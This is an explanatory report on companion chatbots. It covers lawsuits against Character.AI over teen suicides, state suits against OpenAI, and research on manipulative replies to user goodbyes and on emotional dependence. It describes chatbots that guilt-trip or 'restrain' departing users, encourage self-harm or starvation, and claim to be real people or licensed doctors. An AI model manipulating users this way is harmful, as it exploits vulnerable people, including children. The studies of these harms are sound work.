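Free-speech advocates thought the judge should have dealt with the free-speech question immediately. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* called her analysis cursory and pointed out that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling at once. The delay meant that a company with a valid free-speech defence might have to go through an expensive case before a higher court considered that defence. It also meant that Garcia could begin to obtain evidence that only the company had.

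### The other family suits

Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024 on behalf of their children. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) summarises several of the family suits and says they included reports that minors had harmed themselves after using the app. Families in Colorado and New York filed suits in September 2025 alleging highly sexual conversations with minors.

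Another Colorado suit that month concerned Juliana Peralta, who died by suicide in November 2023, aged 13. According to her parents' complaint, she grew close to a video game character called Hero, which told her how much it loved her. Other characters engaged her in sexual conversations. She withdrew from her friends and family, and about a month before her death she told Hero that she was going to write a suicide letter. The television programme *60 Minutes* reported in December 2025 that she had mentioned her intention to kill herself 55 times in the app, which never alerted her parents or sought help for her.

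Juliana died more than three months before Sewell, but her parents sued almost a year after Garcia did. The order in which cases become public is therefore a poor guide to when the harm began. The number of lawsuits does not measure how many children were harmed either, because a family can sue only if it finds the conversations, connects them with what happened and is willing to make them public.

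### How the families learned about the chats

Sewell's parents had warned him about bullying and predatory strangers on the internet. According to the complaint, they, like most parents, had never heard of large language models. They noticed that he was withdrawing but did not see what he was writing. According to the police report, his last act was to chat with Dany. When police opened Juliana's phone, they found Character.AI showing a romantic conversation.

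Garcia told the Senate in September 2025 that she had learned through the lawsuit of other "heartbreaking statements" her son had made in the minutes before his death. Her lawyers had read these messages and referred to them in court filings, but Garcia said she had not been allowed to see them because Character Technologies had claimed they were confidential "trade secrets".

That is one party's account. Companies often mark whole batches of documents as confidential during a lawsuit to keep them from competitors. A chat log does show how a model responds, but a competitor could learn that by opening an account, and Sewell wrote his messages himself. Under the arrangement, lawyers and company staff could read Sewell's last messages, but his mother could not.

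In March 2025, Character.AI introduced Parental Insights, a tool that showed parents how long their child spent in the app and which characters the child talked to most, but not what the child wrote. Teenagers have good reasons to want such privacy, particularly if they are confiding about their parents. A parent using the tool could have noticed heavy use of one character, but not that the child had told that character about suicidal thoughts. A child could also evade the tool by changing the email address on the account.

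### The settlement

Character.AI and Google settled Garcia's lawsuit in January 2026, according to *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026). The settlement was part of a reported package that also resolved suits in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to midwesterncitizen.

The families had good reasons to settle. A trial would have meant years of waiting and public argument about their children's mental health, and they could have lost. A jury might have rejected their claim that the chatbots caused the harm, or a higher court might have accepted the free-speech defence.

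But the settlement came before any jury had decided whether the app was defective or had caused a death, and before any court had decided whether a chatbot's replies are speech. Lawyers in later cases can cite Conway's order, but it does not bind other judges because it is a trial court's ruling.

The public also lost the chance to see the companies' evidence at trial. Garcia's lawyers might have questioned engineers about how they trained the model, whether they had tested it on messages from suicidal teenagers, and what the software did when Sewell wrote about dying. The company might have produced evidence in its favour, such as conversations in which characters directed Sewell towards help.

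The lawsuits put parts of two children's conversations on record, along with evidence that a therapist had treated Sewell without knowing about the app. They also made the companies defend their design choices publicly. The information that stayed hidden was mostly about other users, including how many had expressed suicidal thoughts and how the characters had answered them.

### Why causation is hard to prove in a single death

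To win a wrongful death case, a family generally has to show that the death would probably not have happened without the defendant's wrongdoing. Nobody can observe what Sewell would have done if he had never installed Character.AI or had used a safer version.

The timing supports Garcia's account. Sewell's parents noticed a change within two months of his starting to use the app, his journal shows how much Dany mattered to him, and he was writing to the character just before he died. This evidence is stronger than what exists for most users who come to harm, but it is also consistent with other explanations. A boy who is becoming depressed may turn to a chatbot because he already feels bad, and the conversations may then help him, hurt him or do both. Sewell also had problems at school and had just lost his phone.

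Data on many users could show that an app had caused many deaths and still not be enough to prove any one family's claim. Suppose two million teenagers use an app for a year, and 5 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year without it. About 100 of the users would die by suicide even if the app had no effect. If the app raised the risk by a fifth, about 120 would die, but nobody could tell which 20 deaths it had caused. The chance that it had caused any given death would be 20 in 120, or about 17%. The app would have to double the risk before that chance reached 50%, which is roughly the standard of proof in a civil case.

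Families therefore depend on evidence about the particular person, especially the chat log. But a log may not show why someone acted. When Sewell wrote that he would come home to Dany, he may have believed that dying would unite them, or he may have already decided to die and used the language of their story to say so.

Conway's order required the product claims to concern defects in the app, so a family would also need to show that a better design would have made a difference. A child can easily get past a simple age check. A pop-up with a helpline number might help, but a teenager can close it. An alert to Juliana's parents after the first of her 55 statements would have had a better chance of changing what happened, because it would have reached adults who could act. A court still could not be certain of the outcome, and it would have to weigh the risk that teenagers would stop confiding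 in anyone if they expected an alert.

Courts have also often treated suicide as a person's independent act, which can free others from legal responsibility. That reasoning is less persuasive when the person is 14 and the defendant's software has been sending him messages to come to it.

### The company's changes and the under-18 ban

Character.AI announced safety measures on 22 October 2024, the day Garcia filed her suit. A pop-up would direct users to a suicide prevention line if they typed certain phrases, and users would see a notice after an hour in the app. The company also said it had changed its models for minors to make sensitive or suggestive replies less likely. That December it limited minors to a selection of characters and strengthened its warnings on characters that called themselves therapists or doctors.

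Character.AI made its largest change a year later. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and limit their time in the app until then. Teenagers could still use characters to make videos and stories. The company had previously relied on the age users gave when they signed up, but said it was introducing technology to identify minors.

Character.AI described the ban as "going much further than the law requires" in a statement quoted in The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*. If the ban worked, it would have stopped most teenagers from having the kind of conversation that Sewell and Juliana had. Character.AI also gave users almost four weeks' notice, whereas Luka had given Replika users none. Some teenagers still lost a character they relied on, and the ban did nothing for vulnerable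 adults.

Kentucky alleged that children could still get in by entering a false date of birth. Researchers working with *60 Minutes* did so after the company announced the changes, and they also clicked past a suicide help message and kept chatting. Only the company could estimate how many teenagers were evading the ban. Kentucky also objected to Stories, a feature that remained open to minors and allegedly showed explicit relationships and violence. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that 40 attorneys general were concerned that the restrictions were voluntary and that a future owner could reverse them.

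### Kentucky's complaint

On 8 January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its founders in state court. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) called it the first state action against an AI chatbot. The state asked for the company's profits from the alleged violations, up to $2,000 for each wilful breach of Kentucky's consumer protection law, and a court order to make the app safe.

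Kentucky's main claim is that the company misled consumers about safety. This is easier to prove than the families' claims in one respect, because the state doesn't have to show that the app caused anyone's death. The Kentucky Attorney General cites a statement on Character.AI's website in early 2024 that the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". A single dangerous reply bears directly on whether that statement was misleading, even though it is weak evidence about the cause of a death. The company could answer that it was describing a goal, not promising a perfect record.

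The complaint also alleges that the company acted unlawfully by not disclosing the risks to vulnerable users, even though it had data about those risks that neither governments nor the public could obtain. Kentucky further alleges that the company used children's conversations to improve its model without telling the children or their parents.

Much of the evidence was hidden from readers in January. Kentucky had obtained documents from the company during its investigation and had agreed to redact whatever the company marked as confidential. One paragraph stated that several chatbots had "encouraged users to", but the examples that followed were redacted. The state took no position on whether these passages should stay secret.

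On 7 October 2026 Coleman filed a version without the redactions. The table separates the kinds of material in the complaint.

| Material | What the complaint contains | How far it goes as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted chats | One character insulted a user who disliked their own appearance and urged them to stop eating. Another encouraged a user who was considering self-harm. | Good evidence that the software produced such replies. Horwitz reports that the circumstances of the chats are unclear. |
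| Company records of users' reports | In March 2025 a user wrote to the help centre that a character had mocked their mental illness and told them to kill themselves. The help centre sent an automated reply. | Good evidence that the company received a warning. The email alone does not prove what the character wrote. |
| Company account data | By 13 March 2025 users had declared an age under 18 on over 2.1 million US accounts. | Good evidence that the company knew it had many young users, though not of exactly how many. |
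| The state's characterisations | The app is "defective", and the company ran an "uncontrolled experiment" on children without any safety measures. | Arguments that a court has yet to decide. |

The account data appeared again a week later in a public notice from the state attorneys general, which Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises.

Kentucky says the quoted chats took place in 2025, after the company's first safety changes. If so, the changes did not prevent all such replies. It is unclear whether they made such replies rarer, because the state did not give the total number of conversations or a comparison with earlier years. Horwitz also notes that the filing does not give every user's age, although it alleges that at least some were children.

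Some of the state's claims go further than its evidence. The complaint says the company acted without any safety measures and then describes several, including the pop-up and the parental tool. It also alleges that Shazeer publicly acknowledged that Google considered the technology "too dangerous to release". In the 2023 interview it quotes, Shazeer said more mildly that large companies "have concerns around launching products that can say anything". He went on to talk about launching "as fast as we can", which supports the allegation of haste better than it supports the claim about Google.

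When Kentucky sued, Character.AI told The Record that users' safety was its highest priority and that it had invested heavily in protecting minors. The company said it had been talking to the attorney general's office for months and was disappointed that the state had gone to court. It did not immediately respond to Horwitz's questions about the unredacted version.

Other states had been investigating since Garcia's lawsuit and had tried to negotiate terms with the company. They had not reached an agreement when the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, five days after Kentucky's new filing. According to Bot Mutiny, the states reported possible violations, including chatbots posing as licensed professionals and misleading statements about safety. Pennsylvania's medical board had brought a separate action in May over a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor.

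### The state suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Florida had sued it in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight new suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, as Kentucky had accused Character.AI of doing. The suits also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent, and cite the chatbot's flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to increase engagement and make users dependent. The states coordinated the suits and used the same outside lawyers, and large parts of the complaints are identical, so they should not count as eight independent investigations. But each suit is before a different state court,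 and settling one would not necessarily end the others.

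## Messages that discourage users from leaving

The states suing OpenAI cite ChatGPT's imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company wanted to keep people talking. Researchers can test part of such a claim without a court order by saying goodbye to a chatbot and recording its reply. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School did this with Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan Uğuralp, and they found that several companion apps often pressured people to stay. De Freitas (2026) calls this practice a "relational dark pattern" in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*.

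### Why a goodbye matters

Users of companion chatbots often say goodbye before they leave, as they would to a friend, so the software can still reply. Most other apps detect that a user is leaving only when the screen closes, which is too late to respond. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas called the goodbye a "voluntary signal" and said it would be tempting to use when an app makes money from engagement. People also find it awkward to leave a conversation just after being asked a question.

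In a preliminary study, between 11% and 20% of people explicitly said goodbye to chatbots, depending on the data set. The share rose steeply after longer conversations, to more than half on some apps. A manipulative reply to a goodbye would therefore reach many people who had been talking for a long time, but would miss most short visits.

### The audit of 1,200 goodbyes

The audit covered PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which has a stated social purpose as well as a commercial one. The researchers expected the app not to discourage users from leaving.

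The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of real users to write the user's side of a casual conversation. After four exchanges, they sent a goodbye chosen at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and saved the chatbot's next reply. They did this 200 times on each app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time so that earlier chats would not affect the result. Two of the researchers then sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and almost always agreed.

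| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | The character mentions a selfie and asks whether the user wants to see it. | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 13% |
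| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on as if the user had not said it. | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies, at 59%, followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). With only 200 replies per app, chance could explain the gap between Replika and Character.AI, but not the one between Talkie and Chai. Flourish produced no manipulative replies, though its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

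Press reports give two overall figures for manipulative replies, 37% and 43%. The 37% comes from the paper and excludes Flourish. Of the 1,000 replies from the other five apps, 374 were manipulative, or 37.4%. Including Flourish would lower the rate to 31%. The 43% does not match the paper's total for the audit. It may be an average for the four apps with the highest rates, since leaving out Chai as well as Flourish gives 43.4%. The paper also has a figure of 42.8%, which rounds to 43%, but that is the share of people in a later experiment who answered the chatbot politely.

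If 11% to 20% of users say goodbye and 37% of them get a manipulative reply, about 4% to 7% of visits would end with such a message. This estimate is rough because the audit gave each app equal weight regardless of how many people use it.

The rate also depends on what counts as manipulation. The largest group was remarks like "You're leaving already?", which a polite host might say to a guest. Pleas not to abandon the character and descriptions of physical restraint are much harder to defend, and together they appeared in at most 13% of the 1,000 replies.

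Four exchanges with a simulated new user are also a poor guide to what long-term users see. A character with months of saved memories might send replies that sound gentler or more desperate. But the audit shows that these apps can produce such messages even when the user and character have no prior history.

### Testing the tactics on people

To test whether the messages keep people talking, the researchers built a chatbot called Jessie on OpenAI's GPT-4. In the main experiment, 1,161 people chatted with it for 15 minutes and then said goodbye, as instructed. Each person received one of six replies at random. One was a plain farewell wishing them a calm and peaceful day, and the other five each used a different tactic from the audit. The researchers left out the rarest tactic, which was to ignore the goodbye. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. They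 received extra pay for that time but didn't know this beforehand.

After the plain farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. All five tactics increased both figures. The fear-of-missing-out reply ("Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing.") increased them most, to an average of 3.60 messages and 98 seconds.

The researchers describe the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement after the goodbye. Dividing 3.60 by 0.23 gives nearly 16, so their figure is probably the increase over the plain farewell, not the ratio between the two. The multiple is so high because hardly anyone wrote again after a plain farewell. The absolute gain was between three and four messages and less than a minute and a half. The extra time matters little to one person on one evening, but it would add up to about 23,000 hours of use over a million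 goodbyes.

In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the researchers found no significant difference in how well the fear-of-missing-out reply worked between five-minute and 15-minute conversations. The Harvard Gazette quotes De Freitas as saying, "No one should feel like they're immune to this."

Unlike the plain farewell, the other replies invited an answer. A friendly question about the person's plans for tomorrow might also have kept people talking, but the experiment didn't include one. Its results therefore can't show how much of the effect came from pressure and how much from giving people something to answer.

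The participants were also paid adults, in their forties on average, who said goodbye as instructed. A user who badly needs to sleep might ignore the same message, but a lonely user who has confided in a character for a year might find that much harder. The experiments did not follow participants beyond one conversation, so they show that the tactics can prolong a chat but not that they cause emotional dependence.

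### Curiosity, anger and politeness

The extra time would be much less worrying if people stayed because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers therefore asked participants in the main experiment how curious, angry and guilty Jessie's reply had made them feel, and whether they had expected to enjoy continuing. They then tested which of these statistically accounted for the extra use.

Curiosity partly explained the effect of the fear-of-missing-out reply. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer. This pattern is consistent with people sending a short, irritated answer before leaving. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the increase.

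Ratings people give afterwards are weak evidence of why they acted as they did. The second experiment tests enjoyment better because it compared ratings between randomly assigned groups. The fear-of-missing-out reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but expected enjoyment was about 57 with or without it.

Curiosity can be a good reason to stay when there is something left to find out, such as the end of a film. The researchers wrote Jessie's message before the conversation started and gave everyone in that group the same words, so it didn't refer to anything in particular that was left to say.

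The researchers also read 250 conversations, 50 for each tactic, in which people had sent at least one more message. About 75% of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. After the message about grabbing their arm, one asked, "Are you threatening me?" Another offered to come back after eight that evening. A third reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough." An operator would count all these replies as engagement, although many of these people were trying to leave without being rude.

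Such reassurance resembles the role-taking that Replika users described, though it came after only 15 minutes. Guilt had no effect, but this does not contradict those users' accounts. People usually feel guilt towards someone they are close to, so the researchers had expected little of it in a brief encounter.

### What the tactics cost the company

Messages that keep users in a chat for another minute may make them more likely to quit the app later. To test this, the researchers asked another 1,137 people to imagine using a companion app and read its reply to a goodbye. Participants then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app and how much the company deserved to be sued. The table combines their answers with the results of the main experiment.

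| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Would stop using the app (0 to 100) | Company deserves to be sued (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 17 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 17 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 37 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 20 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 16 |
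| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 31 |

Emotional neglect works poorly for an operator because it kept people for the least extra time and made many of them want to quit. Fear of missing out was the most effective tactic and had no measurable downside for the operator in these ratings. Customers' anger may therefore push companies to switch from emotional neglect to fear of missing out, which is also manipulative.

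De Freitas advised companies to consider dropping the tactics or using only some of them. In an interview with Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas suggested that regulators might need to define which tactics are acceptable, because people are bad at noticing this one. The last experiment only partly supports that reason. Participants rated the fear-of-missing-out reply as more manipulative than a plain farewell but did not hold it against the company.

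Noticing the tactic may still help people resist it. The HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which summarises a newer version of the study, reports that people who perceived an intent to manipulate them were less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

These downsides are less certain than the effects on conversation length, because participants judged an imaginary app from a single exchange and had no relationship to lose by quitting. Some Replika users kept talking to their character even though they called it "toxic".

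### What the replies show about intent

Anyone with an account can count a chatbot's manipulative replies to goodbyes, but they can't tell from the count whether the replies came from the operator's instructions, from training for engagement or from the human writing that the model learned from. De Freitas and his colleagues leave the origin of the messages, and whether designers know about them, as questions for future work. Their claim that some platforms "actively exploit" goodbyes goes further than their evidence.

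Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, argue that large differences between apps point to the platforms' design choices, even where nobody intended a particular message. Imitation of human text in general cannot easily explain why the rate of these messages was 59% on PolyBuzz and zero on Flourish. But the apps' characters also differ. A jealous character in a role-playing app will probably react worse to a goodbye than a wellness coach will, and users write the characters on several of these apps. The replies about grabbing someone's arm read like romance fiction. Flourish shows that a companion chatbot can let people leave, but it differs from the other apps in too many ways to show which difference matters.

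Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that used the tactics, which also complicates the idea that training for engagement produces characters that try to keep users from leaving. Its training may not have rewarded this behaviour, or its rate might have been even lower without the training.

Operators could look for the cause of these messages in their own records, for example by checking whether a reward model scores pleas that make the user feel guilty for leaving higher than plain goodbyes. The findings have been public since 2025, so operators have also had the chance to look for these messages and remove them, whatever the cause.

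### Other dark patterns in chatbots

In a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, Joshi and colleagues sorted 37 dark patterns into five areas. They collected patterns that researchers had described in websites, games and other technology, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples.

| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| Data and memory | A chatbot promises to keep a secret that the company can read. |
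| Misleading information | A platform lets users create chatbots that impersonate real people. |
| Features that prolong use | Replika rewards users for logging in on consecutive days. |
| False social and emotional connection | A character implies that a user who leaves is neglecting it. |
| Pressure to spend money | A character sends a blurred "romantic selfie" that the user must pay to see. |

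Some of these patterns also appear in general assistants. ChatGPT has ended answers with teasers such as "If you want, I'll tell you what it is", which work much like Jessie's "one more thing". OpenAI also added a pop-up that suggests a break after long use. In the version that Joshi and colleagues reproduce, "keep chatting" is a large black button, while the alternative is small text that reads "This was helpful". A user could easily miss that the small text is the option for leaving.

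The taxonomy describes what can happen without measuring how often it does. Joshi and colleagues had no evidence that companies deliberately show advertisements to users at vulnerable moments, and they had not seen a chatbot operator demand payment to prevent the loss of something a user already had. They also cite the farewell audit loosely, saying that 21% of responses accused the user of emotional neglect. Such accusations made up 21% of the manipulative replies, but only about 8% of all replies from the five apps.

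Joshi and colleagues do not think every pattern is harmful, and say a reward for daily use may be acceptable if users understand its purpose and can turn it off. They say operators should avoid exploiting users' emotions altogether, and should not use simulated distress or guilt as the default response to a goodbye. They also recommend giving users summaries of their use and a way to report characters that repeatedly try to stop them from leaving.

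Some adults may want a character who misses them, just as they may want a sad love story. Joshi and colleagues would let users choose role play and simulated emotion rather than make them the default. A user who had asked for a clingy character would at least know why it objected when they tried to log off. Some pleas could still be harmful, because a person can choose a dramatic character and later struggle to leave it.

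### Why telling users that it is AI does not solve the problem

Karpas reports that lawmakers in nearly every US state have introduced bills on chatbot safety over the past two years. Most focus on transparency, for example by requiring regular reminders that the user is talking to a chatbot. Michal Luria, who co-wrote the taxonomy, told Karpas that this approach reflects a misunderstanding of how people use the products. According to Luria, nearly all users know they are talking to AI, but that does not stop them from responding socially.

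Karpas compares companion chatbots to the Tamagotchi, a toy released in 1996 that showed a digital creature on a small screen. The creature died if its owner neglected it. Children and adults knew it was not alive but looked after it anyway. The sociologist Sherry Turkle used the term "Darwinian buttons" for the human responses that such machines trigger by appearing to need care.

The farewell experiments support Luria's argument. The researchers had told participants they would be talking to an AI companion, and all five tactics still worked. One person showed no confusion about what Jessie was but still answered its plea with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". The researchers did not test a reminder shown at the moment of leaving, so they cannot rule out that one would help a little.

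Some Replika users thought a human employee was typing the replies, and Character.AI's characters allegedly told users that they were real people. A clear label saying that the chatbot is software can correct those beliefs, especially for children. It helps much less when someone already knows that the character is software and still feels bad about leaving it.

A warning about the tactic might work better, given the newer finding that people are less curious when they feel manipulated. An app could tell users that its characters sometimes discourage them from leaving and that they can leave without replying. But people may stop reading a notice they see every night, and they would still have to resist a message that the operator could have prevented.

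A rule against using guilt, threats or false teasers when a user says goodbye would apply to the message itself, so regulators would not need to prove why a model produced it. They could repeat the audit with their own accounts, but they would first have to decide whether a remark like "You're leaving already?" breaks the rule.

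## Whether chatbot use causes emotional dependence: trials, surveys and company data

The farewell experiments showed that a clingy goodbye from a chatbot can keep someone chatting for another minute, but emotional dependence would take much longer to develop. Researchers have looked for it by following people for weeks or months and by studying those who already use chatbots heavily. Heavy users are often lonelier than light users, but that alone does not show that the chatbot made them lonely.

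### Which causes which

Suppose a woman who has just moved to a new city talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every night. A survey would record her as a lonely heavy user. The chats may have made her lonely by taking up evenings when she could have met people. She may instead have turned to the chatbot because she was already lonely. Or depression may have caused both, by making her avoid company and keeping her awake with her phone. All three explanations fit the same survey answers, and more than one can be true at once.

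Surveys that question the same people repeatedly can show which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later change in connection.

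There is some evidence for both directions, and the result depends on the measure. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) also links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being, through less contact with other people. But a divorce or a lost job between two surveys could increase both someone's chatbot use and their loneliness.

Random assignment deals with this problem. If researchers choose at random who talks to a chatbot, the groups will be about equally lonely at the start, so a later difference is probably due to the chatbot. This works only for what they assigned at random.

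### The MIT and OpenAI trial

OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before it began working with the MIT Media Lab, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. One of the researchers described the project as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find".

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports on a four-week trial that recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants received $100 and a ChatGPT account, which they had to use for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions: text only, a voice with a neutral and professional manner, or a voice with a more engaging manner. They also randomly assigned each person one of three tasks: discussing personal topics, such as a treasured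 memory, discussing practical ones, such as saving money, or talking about anything they chose.

Questionnaires covered loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning signs of compulsive or unhealthy use. On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month than at the start, but they also socialised less. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the researchers could not tell whether these changes would have happened without it.

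In the trial's best-known finding, the tenth of participants who spent the most time with ChatGPT socialised less by the end and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. But participants chose how much to use it beyond five minutes a day, so this is the same kind of link that surveys find, and the same three explanations apply. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written jointly with the MIT team, calls the link between extended use and worse outcomes a correlation.

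The randomly assigned versions and tasks had mixed effects. For the same amount of use, people using either voice reported less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than people using text, though this advantage faded with longer use. People assigned personal conversations reported more loneliness than those assigned open-ended ones, but less dependence and problematic use. The engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text.

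This last result is less reassuring than it seems. The researchers adjusted their comparisons for how long people used ChatGPT, but the version may affect how long people use it. The most common combination among the heaviest users was the engaging voice with no set task. If an engaging voice does harm by keeping people talking longer, comparing people who talked for the same amount of time will hide that harm.

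The trial could have missed harm in other ways too. About 61% of the recruits did not finish, and they may have differed from those who did. The researchers first measured emotional dependence at the end of week one, so they could not see any change in the first few days.

### OpenAI's analysis of its own traffic

OpenAI also analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations with classifiers, which used a language model to answer set questions about each conversation, such as whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name. No employee read the conversations. A survey in the app received 4,076 responses.

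Phang and colleagues looked closely at people who were among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day. About 6,000 of these people wrote or spoke mostly in English. For most classifiers, the majority of them triggered the classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. But the top tenth triggered the classifiers regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. This group would barely affect an average over all users.

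The signs mostly held steady or became less common over time, though they increased for a minority of users. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in these users' lives was responsible.

Ordinary usage data can be misleading about how voice affects users. In an earlier sample of about 400,000 conversations, most of the emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice chats as in text chats. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text in the trial, text users' messages contained more emotional signs than voice users' did. The most likely explanation is that people who wanted an emotional conversation had been choosing voice in the earlier sample.

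OpenAI could have run such an experiment on its customers without telling them. Phang and colleagues recruited volunteers instead because, they wrote, users should know about and consent to experiments on their emotional well-being. The principle is good, but A/B tests for engagement can also affect well-being, and companies run those without asking users.

### Making a chatbot more or less friendly

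Critics of companion chatbots worry most about software that acts as if it wants a relationship. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this behaviour directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

The researchers changed the model's manner with a steering vector, a list of numbers that software multiplies by a chosen value, λ, and adds to the model's internal state. A positive λ made the model warmer, funnier and more likely to claim feelings or ask about the user's life. A negative λ made it cold and formal, and at zero it behaved as usual. The researchers created five versions with λ between −1 and +1. Users can't talk a chatbot out of a steering vector as easily as they can talk it out of a written instruction.

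The main trial involved 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the population, and 89% completed it. Participants were randomly assigned one version of the model, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional topics or British politics, and to use a model that either did or did not remember earlier chats. The table compares people who had the relationship-seeking versions (positive λ) with people who had the cold ones (negative λ).

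| Outcome | Difference with a relationship-seeking chatbot |
|---|---|
| Found it engaging | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| Found it helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Felt connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Felt sad when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Saw it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intended to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month | No difference |
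| Loneliness and social connection after a month | No clear difference |

The friendly versions lost much of their appeal over the month, going from 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session to only 4 points more in the twentieth. Yet people grew sadder at the end of conversations, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a gap between "wanting" and "liking", which psychologists also see in addiction. They add that companies commonly train chatbots on users' first reactions, which overestimate how much people will like a friendly chatbot later.

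The effects were greatest at a moderate setting, λ = 0.5. At the warmest setting, people liked the chatbot less and became less attached to it than at the moderate one. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that models became steadily more relationship-seeking over that period. The median 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.3, so ordinary assistants were approaching the level with the greatest effect.

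About 23% of the trial's participants showed what the paper calls signals of dependency formation, meaning that over the month they wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. This was the share across all the versions, including the coldest one, so the friendly design did not cause all of it. For every 23 people who had a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern. When the friendly version was combined with emotional topics, as it would be in a companion app, there was one more for every 11 people.

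This is the best evidence so far that an operator's design choices can cause attachment. It doesn't show that they cause emotional dependence, which requires distress or harm. Participants' "wanting" score was their rating of how sad they felt when a conversation ended, and that rating can rise each week without the person being any worse off.

The only sign of harm to health was that people assigned to emotional conversations ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to talk about politics. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person down about two places in a group of 100. People in a separate study, who had talked to the chatbot only once, did about as well as those assigned to emotional conversations, so these conversations may have failed to help people rather than hurt them. That comparison is weaker, though, because the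 researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

### Trials published in 2026

A much larger French trial did find harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual, providing a comparison group that the MIT and OpenAI trial lacked. Compared with that group, the people asked to chat became lonelier and less satisfied with life, reported more depressive feelings and ate more dinners alone.

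*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a trial with 12,365 participants. Those asked to chat with an AI rated their AI conversations as more pleasant than the comparison group did, but spent less time with friends and family. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may sometimes prolong brooding or reinforce a grievance, leaving a person less inclined to go out or call somebody. The trial did not test that explanation.

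With so many participants, even a small average effect can be statistically clear. Fréget, Reshef and Senik calculated in their preregistered plan, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), that they could detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, the same size as the effect of emotional topics in the UK trial. A harm of that size would matter little to most individuals but could matter a good deal across a country.

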